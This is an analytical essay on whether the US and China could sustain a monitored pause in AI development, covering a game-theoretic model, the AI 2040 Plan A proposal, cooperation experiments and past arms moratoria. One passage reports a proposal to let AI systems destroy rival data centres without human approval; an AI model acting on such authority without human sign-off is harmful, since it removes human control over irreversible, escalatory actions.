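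American officials have argued against delay on the grounds that the competition is close. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) cite several of these officials in *The AI Race Isn't Real* before arguing the opposite. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans subject to Chinese-controlled AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment (AI that does not fully share human goals).

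The case against a delay with outsiders assumes only that they keep working, not that they are reckless or especially capable. After a year, Gan's follower has caught up with a country that paused throughout, and the next advance may come from a programme with weaker safety research that accepted none of the rules. An open-weight outsider would then make its system available to everyone, including developers inside the agreement who want to resume. If AI systems become able to improve themselves, even a short lead might become permanent. Members who foresee this would refuse to delay in the first place.

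Arbel and Tokson reply that a leader's progress also helps its followers. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it kept its methods largely secret. But competitors learned from the release that a model could become much more capable by working through a problem at length before answering, so they knew which direction to pursue. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Followers can also train their models on a leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had done this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

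Gan's formula shows how strong this reply could be. Suppose again that a follower is six months behind and moving at the leader's speed. If the leader continues, the follower reaches the leader's current level in six months and advances the same distance beyond it by month 12. The table shows how long these steps take if the leader stops, assuming the follower's own research runs at a constant speed.

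| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Reaches the halted leader | Goes as far again |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | month 6 | month 12 |
| 50% | month 8 | month 20 |
| 80% | month 12 | month 42 |

If the follower copies nothing, it takes the lead six months after the leader stops, and its own progress does not slow. If copying supplies 80 percent of its progress, the further advance arrives 30 months later than it would have if the leader had kept going. Growing computing power and help from AI systems would shorten these times, but a follower that has caught up would still have nothing left to copy.

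This reply better supports the claim that a delay slows dangerous development than the claim that the leader keeps its position. Even at 80 percent, the follower catches up after a year and then moves ahead. A government could accept that outcome if it cared mainly about the danger, but not if it cared mainly about staying first.

Arbel and Tokson also question how much staying first is worth. They argue that without a finish line, a lead would last only if the winner used it to disable its competitor permanently. They doubt that self-improving AI would change this, because returns to research usually diminish and progress would still depend on hardware and electricity. This is the least certain part of their argument, because a lead of a few months could mean a large difference in capability if research sped up as much as it does in Gan's takeoff model.

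They also acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories and practical manufacturing knowledge that is hard to copy. AI methods spread more easily, but using them at scale requires chips that are still hard to obtain or make. A leader that controls access to chips might therefore slow a follower's own research, which determines how fast the follower can advance once it has nothing left to copy.

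Outsiders thus limit how long a shared delay can last, but they do not clearly rule one out. A delay of several months may be possible if the outsiders are far behind and depend heavily on copying. If a country is close behind and has strong research of its own, the delay would have to be much shorter unless that country joined it. Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a bargain, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

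## A calibrated simulation of a monitored pause between two countries

In the simulation in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leading country that pauses alone can wait at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That limit disappears if the follower pauses too. In a joint pause, both countries stop capability research at the start of takeoff and continue their safety research. The global risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 29 percent if the leader pauses alone for 12 months. With a joint pause, the risk is 27 percent after 12 months, 7 percent after 24, and 2.3 percent after 36. A 12-month joint pause is therefore hardly safer than a unilateral one, but a joint pause can last longer.

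These figures again assume that the first country to complete its takeoff ends the danger from both. If the follower, with its slower safety research, still completes its development, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

The figures also assume that both countries comply, but each might do better by advancing secretly while the other waits. Gan therefore adds a game that models whether two governments would agree to a monitored pause and keep to it.

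### The agreement game

The game covers the decisions that the two governments make at one review date during a pause:

1. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, m. This is the average number of findings per month that monitors would make if one country were cheating.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
3. If it accepts, each country pays 27m for the monitoring, in the same units as the payoffs.
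4. Each country then pauses or secretly advances, without knowing what the other has chosen.
5. If only one country advances, monitors may discover it. If they do so within the response window, which is the time the other country has to act before it loses its position, that country can restart its own development or keep waiting.

All findings are true and public, and a country that has started to advance can't stop again.

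Gan sets the payoff for surviving at 1 and the payoff for strategic control at 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both race, while a country whose secret advance goes unanswered takes all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

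| What happens to a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. Monitoring can change the outcome because a country that discovers the other's secret advance in time gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting, so it does better to restart. The cheater then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, with no penalty beyond the return to a race.

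### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both will pay

If the response window is w months, monitors miss a secret advance with probability e^(−mw). A country that cheats can therefore expect

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)),

while a country that complies gets 2.5. The monitoring fee drops out of the comparison because the country has already paid it. Cheating does not pay if e^(−mw) is at most 1.5/2.2, which means that

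m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so w is 12 and m has to be at least 0.032. At that intensity, monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret advance and would have about a 32 percent chance of discovering it within the 12-month window.

A chance as low as 32 percent that the rival responds in time is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater can lose more than it can gain. A country that complies gets 2.5. A cheater gets 3.2 if nobody responds, a gain of 0.7, but only 1.0 if the rival responds in time, a loss of 1.5. At 32 percent, the expected gain (0.68 × 0.7) and the expected loss (0.32 × 1.5) are both about 0.48, so the country has no reason to cheat.

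But a government might still cheat at this level of monitoring, perhaps because it valued control more than Gan assumes or thought the monitors were less effective. Its secret advance would then succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

The countries would not pay that much. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each of them than racing, so neither will accept a monitoring bill above 1.5. With a cost of 27 per unit, this limits m to

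1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month.

With these numbers, even the most intensive monitoring that both countries would accept gives them only about a 49 percent chance of catching a secret advance in time, meaning within 12 months.

If m can satisfy both limits, cooperation is supportable, meaning that mutual compliance can be an equilibrium that both countries willingly enter. Monitoring makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it, because racing is still an equilibrium too. A country that expects its rival to cheat does best by advancing.

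### Why the response window shrinks

The capability gap stays fixed during an equal pause, but the time the follower needs to catch up falls as both countries add chips. Deterring a secret advance therefore takes more and more monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
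| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0. After 24 months, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would rather race. The two limits on monitoring meet in month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. This is the last review date at which cooperation can be sustained in the example.

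A fixed inspection standard can therefore become too weak as the pause continues. Suppose monitors always detect a secret advance within ten months. That is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a follower that cheats in month 12 catches up in 8.6 months. The agreement would have to require faster detection as time passed, or end sooner.

### What moves the date

The last supportable date depends heavily on the price of monitoring and on how quickly a country can respond.

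| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting development takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

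A country that takes a month to restart loses that month from its response window. Late in the second year, the window shrinks by only about a quarter of a month for each month of the pause, so a one-month restart delay ends cooperation about four months earlier.

The figure for half-price monitoring reaches the game's limit. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, and a country that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended.

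Matched safety research lowers the risk without changing the follower's catch-up time. Gan supposes that the agreement commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and that monitors verify this. In the simulation, this lowers the risk after a 36-month joint pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the payoff of pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable window falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months.

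Verifying safety research would also add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than in the original example if the increase were less than 27 percent. Inspectors who already had access to the data centres might be able to verify the research for less.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The 12-month window depends on the follower copying most of what it knows. The follower's own research is only as productive as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would be.

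A follower with stronger research leaves less time for cooperation. If copying supplies 41 percent of its progress at the start of the pause instead of 81 percent, it catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation can be sustained only until month 2.5. If it has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the original example, which is more than the countries would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, because the shortest workable window would fall to 3.4 months.

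If the countries are equal in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately. If any lead is enough to win control, the response window is zero and monitoring cannot deter cheating. The countries have time to respond only if a small lead is not decisive and a larger one takes time to build.

Suppose that building a decisive lead takes Δ months at the start of the pause. After d months of pausing, it takes

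(1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

months, where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 5.8 percent in Gan's model. If Δ is 12, the window falls to 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 after two, and cooperation is supportable until month 12.4. If Δ is 18, it lasts until month 22.8. If Δ is six, an agreement cannot start at the original monitoring cost.

The same formula shows a weakness in the main example, where the follower's window shrinks but the leader's stays fixed at 12 months. The leader's compute grows too, so a secret advance by the leader should also get faster. If 12 months of full-speed progress at the start of takeoff would give the leader a decisive advantage, its window shrinks faster than the follower's, and the last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

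Gan also varies how the countries would share control after a race. If the leader expects 55 percent instead of half, the date falls to month 10.8, and at 60 percent it falls to month 2.9. The pause preserves each country's share of control, so a follower with a smaller share gains less from pausing and has more to win by cheating. An equal delay may therefore be hard to sustain because the follower dislikes the relative position it preserves.

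### Which results depend on chosen numbers

Gan chose the values of survival and control, the risks in the game and the cost of monitoring. No evidence supports one set of national values over another, so month 18.9 illustrates the mechanism and does not forecast how long a treaty would last.

The result changes considerably when the game uses the risks from the takeoff simulation, which are 2.3 percent for cooperating through a 36-month pause and 80 percent for racing from the start. With only a 20 percent chance of survival, restarting would recover strategic control worth 0.4 but add 0.6 in development costs alone. The country would do better to keep waiting even after discovering a secret advance, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

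Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, so a country's threat to rejoin it becomes believable after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then last until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth less and can last only until month 0.1. An agreement can therefore fail because the race is too dangerous for a country to rejoin or because it is not dangerous enough to justify monitoring.

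The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. Gan proves that catch-up time falls during a pause whenever the follower does some research of its own and its research capacity keeps growing. The window also shrinks in every variation with near-equal rivals, except where it is already zero. Lengthening takeoff from 18 to 36 months moves the last supportable date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

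The speed of takeoff affects how much the pause reduces risk. With the slower takeoff, a 36-month joint pause leaves a global risk of 10.3 percent instead of 2.3 percent. The follower accounts for 8.9 percentage points of that risk, and if it matched the leader's safety research, the total would fall to 1.5 percent.

The result also depends on what counts as losing. Gan assumes a country loses its position when its rival passes the level at which that country paused. But if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still finish takeoff first, in month 39.6. It would have far more compute, and the follower would have nobody left to copy. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile for the follower only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example as a military advantage.

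### Plan A's five-year pause

The best-developed proposal for a pause of this kind is Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI systems are about as capable as top human experts, and resume development in 2040.

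Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains that before the pause the two countries would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time and rate. Inspectors would trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips and place them in data centres that both countries could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret programme using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

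That estimate addresses hidden chips, but Gan's test also applies to declared chips, since a country could break the agreement and use them. A 60-month pause is much longer than any supportable period in the main example. If compute kept doubling every six months, the calibrated follower's catch-up time would fall to about 1.2 months near the end of the pause. Monitoring would then have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes.

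Plan A's compute would grow more slowly than that. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites the project's own figures of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year between 2034 and 2040, or roughly 26 to 100 percent a year. Since Plan A publishes all research, Gan's formula for equals probably fits it best. If a decisive lead takes 12 months to build when the pause begins, and the other inputs stay the same, cooperation is supportable for the following periods:

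| Yearly growth in compute during the pause | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| 26% | 60 |
| 58% | 32 |
| 100% | 22 |

The pause could last five years only at the slowest growth rate. Even that estimate is probably too long, because compute would already have grown enormously before the pause began.

Forethought calculates that compute would increase about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would therefore last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

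Compute has a weaker effect in Gan's model, where a hundredfold increase makes research ten times as fast, but a year's progress would still take only about five weeks. If a decisive lead took about five weeks to build, the response window would start far below 6.9 months. The countries would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example and would have to respond much faster.

Monitoring may be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, report that the initial verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Gan's monitoring cost has no dollar equivalent, so these figures can't be put into the model, but they suggest that slow detection and response could be a bigger obstacle than the price of equipment. Gan also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect sensitive facilities.

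The AI Futures Project acknowledges that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff if an agreement collapsed. It proposes mutually assured compute destruction, a threat to destroy a cheater's computing capacity. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

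Forethought doubts that this would work quickly enough. If detection or destruction took several days, a cheater might finish an intelligence explosion, or copy its new models and methods elsewhere, before it lost its data centres. The threat would also be harder to arrange among three or more powers, because two of them could cheat together.

Forethought worries most that a country might choose not to retaliate, and Gan's condition for a credible response helps explain why. In the original game, a country that restarts after discovering a secret advance has good reason to do so, because it recovers strategic control worth 1.2 and loses 0.8. Under Plan A, both countries would probably lose their data centres, and they would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could replace them. The cheater might still keep the algorithms it had developed. A government would retaliate only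 if it considered an uncontrolled intelligence explosion even worse than losing most of its economy.

As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make retaliation more certain, but it would also make a false alarm extremely damaging. Gan's game leaves out this danger because it assumes that every finding is true.

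Forethought's main alternative is to stop the growth of hardware and let capability advance slowly through better software. In Gan's model, a pause would then not shorten the response window, because a country that cheated later would have no more compute than one that cheated earlier. But software is easier to steal than chips, so a hidden programme might benefit from the permitted research. Systems that rely on more compute may also be easier to oversee, for example because a large model can reason in readable text. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first, since governments could add chips later more easily than they could persuade anyone to destroy them.

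## Laboratory experiments on cooperation when cheating can be answered

The pacing game and Gan's game between two countries both assume that a party will hold back if it expects its rival to respond quickly enough to cheating. Economists have tested this assumption with people, mostly students playing for small sums.

### How fast the other player can react

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, to play 60-second prisoner's dilemmas. Two players who cooperated for the whole minute earned 10 points each. A player who defected alone earned 14 or 18 points a minute, depending on the game, while the other earned nothing. If both defected, each earned 4 or 8. A point was worth five cents, and the average student earned about $17.50. Partners changed after every game, so nobody could punish a defector in a later one.

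In the continuous version, each player saw the other's switches immediately. In a second version, players saw each other's choices only every 7.5 seconds, and in a third, only at the end of the minute. The table gives the median share of time that both players cooperated after they had played 12 games.

| Points for defecting alone / both defecting | Immediate view | View every 7.5 seconds | View at the end |
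|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

In the continuous version, the median response to a defection took 0.62 seconds. To see why this matters, suppose the partner would cooperate to the end unless provoked, and needs τ seconds to respond. A defector then earns x points a minute for τ seconds and y for the rest of the game, instead of 10 throughout. Defecting pays only if the time left is shorter than

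τ(x − y)/(10 − y).

With payoffs of 18 and 4 and a response time of 0.62 seconds, a player gains by defecting only in the last 1.4 seconds. If the response takes 7.5 seconds, this is true of the last 17.5 seconds. Raising the lower payoff from 4 to 8, with the same 7.5-second response time, extends that period to the last 37.5 seconds, more than half the game.

Players in the continuous version behaved much like this. Almost half never saw mutual cooperation break down, and when it did break down for good, the median pair had less than three seconds left. Defections before the last ten seconds were usually brief, and 85 percent of the pairs eventually resumed cooperating.

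A strict argument from the end of the game predicts no cooperation at all, because each player wants to defect just before the other does. Friedman and Oprea explain the cooperation by assuming that players ignore small losses. For one group of strategies, they predict that the median pair will cooperate for a share of the game equal to

1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y),

where τ is now the response time as a fraction of the game. They then tested this in new sessions with payoffs of 18 and 4, dividing the minute into between 2 and 60 steps. Cooperation never got going with two or four steps, rose almost in a straight line as the steps became shorter, and came close to the continuous level with 60.

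Under this formula, cooperation disappears when the response time reaches 8 to 30 percent of the game's length, depending on the payoffs. In a 12-month pause, that would be a lag of one to three and a half months. The conversion is only an analogy, but as in the pacing game, the tolerable lag depends heavily on how much a player gains by cheating.

Cooperation was easier in the experiment than it would be between AI developers. In the continuous version, a player who switched to defection nearly always gained less than one cent, which is easy to ignore, but a government might not ignore a chance of strategic control. Defection also gave no lasting advantage, because the players earned equal amounts again once both had defected, whereas a cheater in the pacing game keeps its lead for good.

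### Fixed and uncertain end dates

A pause with an announced end date might unravel because each side could plan to cheat shortly before it. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* with 240 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna. Each played 23 games against different partners and could switch between cooperating and defecting every 0.16 seconds. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1 point a second, and mutual defection paid nothing. A lone defector gained 2 points a second while the other player lost 2. Participants earned about 16 euros on average.

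Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds. In others, a random draw after every 0.16 seconds decided whether the game would end, with the same expected lengths. The median player cooperated for the following share of the time:

| Expected length | Fixed end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 84% | 85% |
| 20 seconds | 79% | 47% |

A known end date therefore did not harm cooperation, and in short games it helped. Cooperation still collapsed shortly before a fixed end, but the collapse came later as players gained experience. In the 60-second games, cooperating pairs stopped cooperating for good an average of 17.7 seconds before the end in their first six games and 7.1 seconds before it in their last five. In experiments with separate rounds, by contrast, players usually learn to defect earlier.

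Bigoni and colleagues attribute the low cooperation in short games of random length to slower learning. Some of these games ended within a few seconds, before the partner could respond, so defectors sometimes did well and took longer to change their approach. Average cooperation was 52 percent in the short random games, 57 percent when other players faced the same varied lengths but knew each one in advance, and 63 percent in games that always lasted 20 seconds.

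This is mild evidence in favour of giving a pause in AI development a fixed end date, provided that responses to cheating are fast. But the players had many chances to learn, and governments may get only one attempt at a pause. In the first six games, between 25 and 41 percent of players followed strategies that began with defection. Competition would also continue after a real pause, so a country that cheated in the last month would start the next race with a lead, while a player who defected in the last second gained only a few points.

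### Hidden actions and larger groups

In both continuous-time experiments, players saw every move with certainty. Bigoni and colleagues warn that imperfect monitoring could limit or eliminate cooperation when people act frequently. The results therefore support the models' account of what happens after a party discovers cheating, but they don't show that people would cooperate if a rival could hide its research.

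Adding players also weakens the effect. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, Charness, Friedman and Oprea had groups of four contribute to a common fund for ten minutes, either continuously or at ten separate moments. Continuous play helped less than it had in simpler two-player games, apparently because the groups had trouble coordinating. One reason may be that a player who stops contributing in response to one defector also hurts the two who are still cooperating. Three or four AI companies could face the same problem. Neither this experiment nor those with pairs included an outsider who could keep advancing while the others waited.

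### A danger point that nobody can locate

In the experiments so far, the players' only reason to hold back was the other player's response. In climate experiments, players also fear a shared catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that groups almost always avoided a catastrophe when they knew the threshold that would trigger it. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location was uncertain, while uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do made little difference.

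Their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each member of a ten-person group could contribute ten chips that cost 10 cents each and ten that cost one euro each. Each contributed chip paid 5 cents to every member. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, everyone lost 15 euros. In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, the computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150, and members knew only the range.

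Uncertainty about the threshold changes a player's incentive to contribute. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, and the other players have brought the total into that range. Another one-euro chip then lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who buys it. The chip also pays that player 5 cents, so it isn't worth buying for the player alone, but it is worth two euros to the group as a whole.

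| Threshold | Value of another one-euro chip to the player | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

When the range is wider than about 16, the chip is no longer worth its price, and the players' situation changes from a coordination game like the stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma. The results changed at the same width, although more than half of the groups failed even with the narrow range.

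AI developers who don't know at what capability a system becomes catastrophic are in a similar position. One more month of restraint lowers each developer's estimate of the danger only slightly, while the sacrifice is certain. Better evidence about where the danger begins could make a shared delay easier to sustain, even if monitoring didn't improve. The comparison is limited because only the total mattered in the experiment, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one, but a single developer that crosses a dangerous level could cause a catastrophe however careful the others are.

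Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better evidence still helps if it arrives late. They gave 240 people at an Australian university $40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, players could contribute $0, $2 or $4, and if a group missed its threshold, its members lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and in round six some of these groups unexpectedly received a narrower range. Each condition had ten groups.

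| What the group knew | Average contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The most precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of success also rose, from 42 to 61 percent, but with so few groups this could be due to luck. Only two of the ten groups with this warning contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, although that would have cost each player only $2 more than an equal share of $120. Groups tended to aim for the middle of the range, which is worrying if people with the same habit would decide how long a pause should last.

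Hurlstone and colleagues also asked players to make non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions. When the threshold was known, proposals, pledges and payments nearly matched. When it was highly uncertain, players pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged.

In an earlier experiment on unequal burdens, the computer made three of the six players contribute the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three contribute nothing. The players who had been spared, and so had more money left, went on giving much less. But groups succeeded far more often when players could announce what they intended to give, because the richer players then promised to make up part of the difference. A leader that had already waited longer than its rivals might likewise need them to promise to do more later.

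### People in an AI race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment closer to the subject. It analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, each playing a company racing against one other company. A safe choice advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. After the fifth round, every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two shared the prize if they were level. A winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to its share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

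The payoffs for a nine-round race show how strong the temptation was. Two players who always chose the safe option would earn 59 points each. If both always chose the unsafe option, each could expect 27 points at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. But a player who made a single unsafe choice that the other didn't answer would win the whole prize, with an expected payoff of about 100 points at either level of risk. The other player could catch up by making an unsafe choice in the next round, unless the race ended first.

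Participants often answered a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own. When the two companies were level and a participant had just chosen the safe option, the odds that the participant would now choose the unsafe one were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just chosen it. This supports the assumption that cheating provokes a response, but it doesn't show that the prospect of a response prevents cheating. Participants made many unsafe choices even when the maximum risk was 90 percent, about as many as when it was 60 percent.

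The researchers had planned in advance to test whether choices differed between those two levels of risk and whether people's general attitude to risk predicted their choices. Neither test found an effect. They found the response to rivals and the effect of falling behind in exploratory analyses. The effect of falling behind is less certain, because it was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It also seemed to apply mainly after both players had played safe.

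Participants could see each other's choices and progress, and the risk fell only on whoever had caused it. They could not agree to wait, so the evidence for a shared delay remains indirect. The paper lists a coordinated slowdown among the measures that future experiments should test. A direct test would let players agree to a pause, hide some of their progress, and learn about each other's progress after a lag the experimenter could vary.

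### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same two-player race to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

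Much of the difference between the models and people does not show in the averages. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54 percent was close to the human rate, but its choices did not depend strongly on any one feature of the race. The rival's last move was the best predictor of choices for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the distance between the companies. Most models also kept to a narrow set of patterns, whereas the human players' behaviour varied widely.

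In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was in front, which resembles the human pattern. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model made unsafe choices more often when it was in front (63 percent) than when it was last (50 percent).

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoffs only 17 percent. Stronger models might do much better, but until researchers check them in the same way, simulated races between language models are weak evidence about how companies or governments would respond to cheating.

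## Past moratoria and shared testing rules outside AI

The people in these experiments played for small sums, but governments and companies have also waited together when much more was at stake. Three cases resemble the kinds of delay that people propose for AI. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to stop building battleships for a fixed period. In 1958 the nuclear powers stopped testing weapons without agreeing on an end date. Drug companies must test every new product before selling it, under a rule with no end date.

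### The ten-year halt in battleship building

In 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed that the main naval powers build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, his plan also required them to scrap those under construction and keep American, British and Japanese fleet tonnage in a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 largely followed this plan and added France and Italy. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, gives the final allowances as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

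The negotiators had to make exceptions before the halt could begin. Japan wanted to keep its new battleship *Mutsu*, so the United States completed two ships that were more than 90 percent finished. Britain had no battleships under construction and was falling behind in quality, so it gained the right to build two. An immediate halt would have favoured whichever navy had just finished new ships. AI developers could have a similar dispute if a pause began just before one of them completed a training run.

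The countries kept their relative positions in battleships. By the early 1930s, according to StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties*, the United States had two-thirds more battleships than Japan, matching the ratio of their tonnage allowances. It also had about 80 percent more heavy guns and 73 percent more firepower.

Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty limited the size of cruisers, destroyers and submarines to 10,000 tons but not their number. Navies shifted their competition to cruisers until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those as well. Japan had also obtained limits on American and British bases in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this made Japan dominant there despite its smaller fleet.

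Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had his own reason to accept the lower ratio. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he saw mutual limits would also shrink the American fleet, while an arms race would have heavily burdened Japan's economy. A country that builds more slowly than its rivals can end up in a better relative position after a shared halt than after a race.

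Compliance with the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty was simple to monitor. The signatories had to tell each other which ships they were replacing and when their governments had authorised the new ones. Battleships take years to build in large shipyards, so a government had little chance of hiding a new one for long. A country that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice, and its departure would release everyone else. Germany and the Soviet Union did not sign, but neither had a comparable fleet in the 1920s.

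The London treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records. Japan came to want equality with the two larger navies. It gave notice in December 1934 and, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, walked out of the next conference on 15 January 1936. American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they expected to win any race that followed. The United States and Britain signed a new treaty with France later that year, without Japan.

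The battleship halt lasted about 15 years. It ended because Japan no longer accepted the position that the treaty preserved and left, not because of secret battleship building. In Gan's simulation, a follower with a small share of control might leave for the same reason.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear moratorium was much looser. In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend tests for a year from 31 October while it negotiated a test ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to the talks but not to the suspension. Britain also stopped testing, and so did the Soviet Union after a last test on 3 November. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the United States ended its formal commitment in December 1959 but promised public notice before any new test. A few days later Khrushchev pledged not to test unless the West did.

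The nuclear testing moratorium lasted 34 months. On 1 September 1961, a day or two after announcing its decision to resume, the Soviet Union began a series of 45 tests in 65 days. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) is the most detailed American history of this period. Ogle was a senior test official at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the colleagues who completed the book after his death wanted the United States to stay ready to test. Their advice reflects that aim, but the book draws on original documents and more than 70 interviews.

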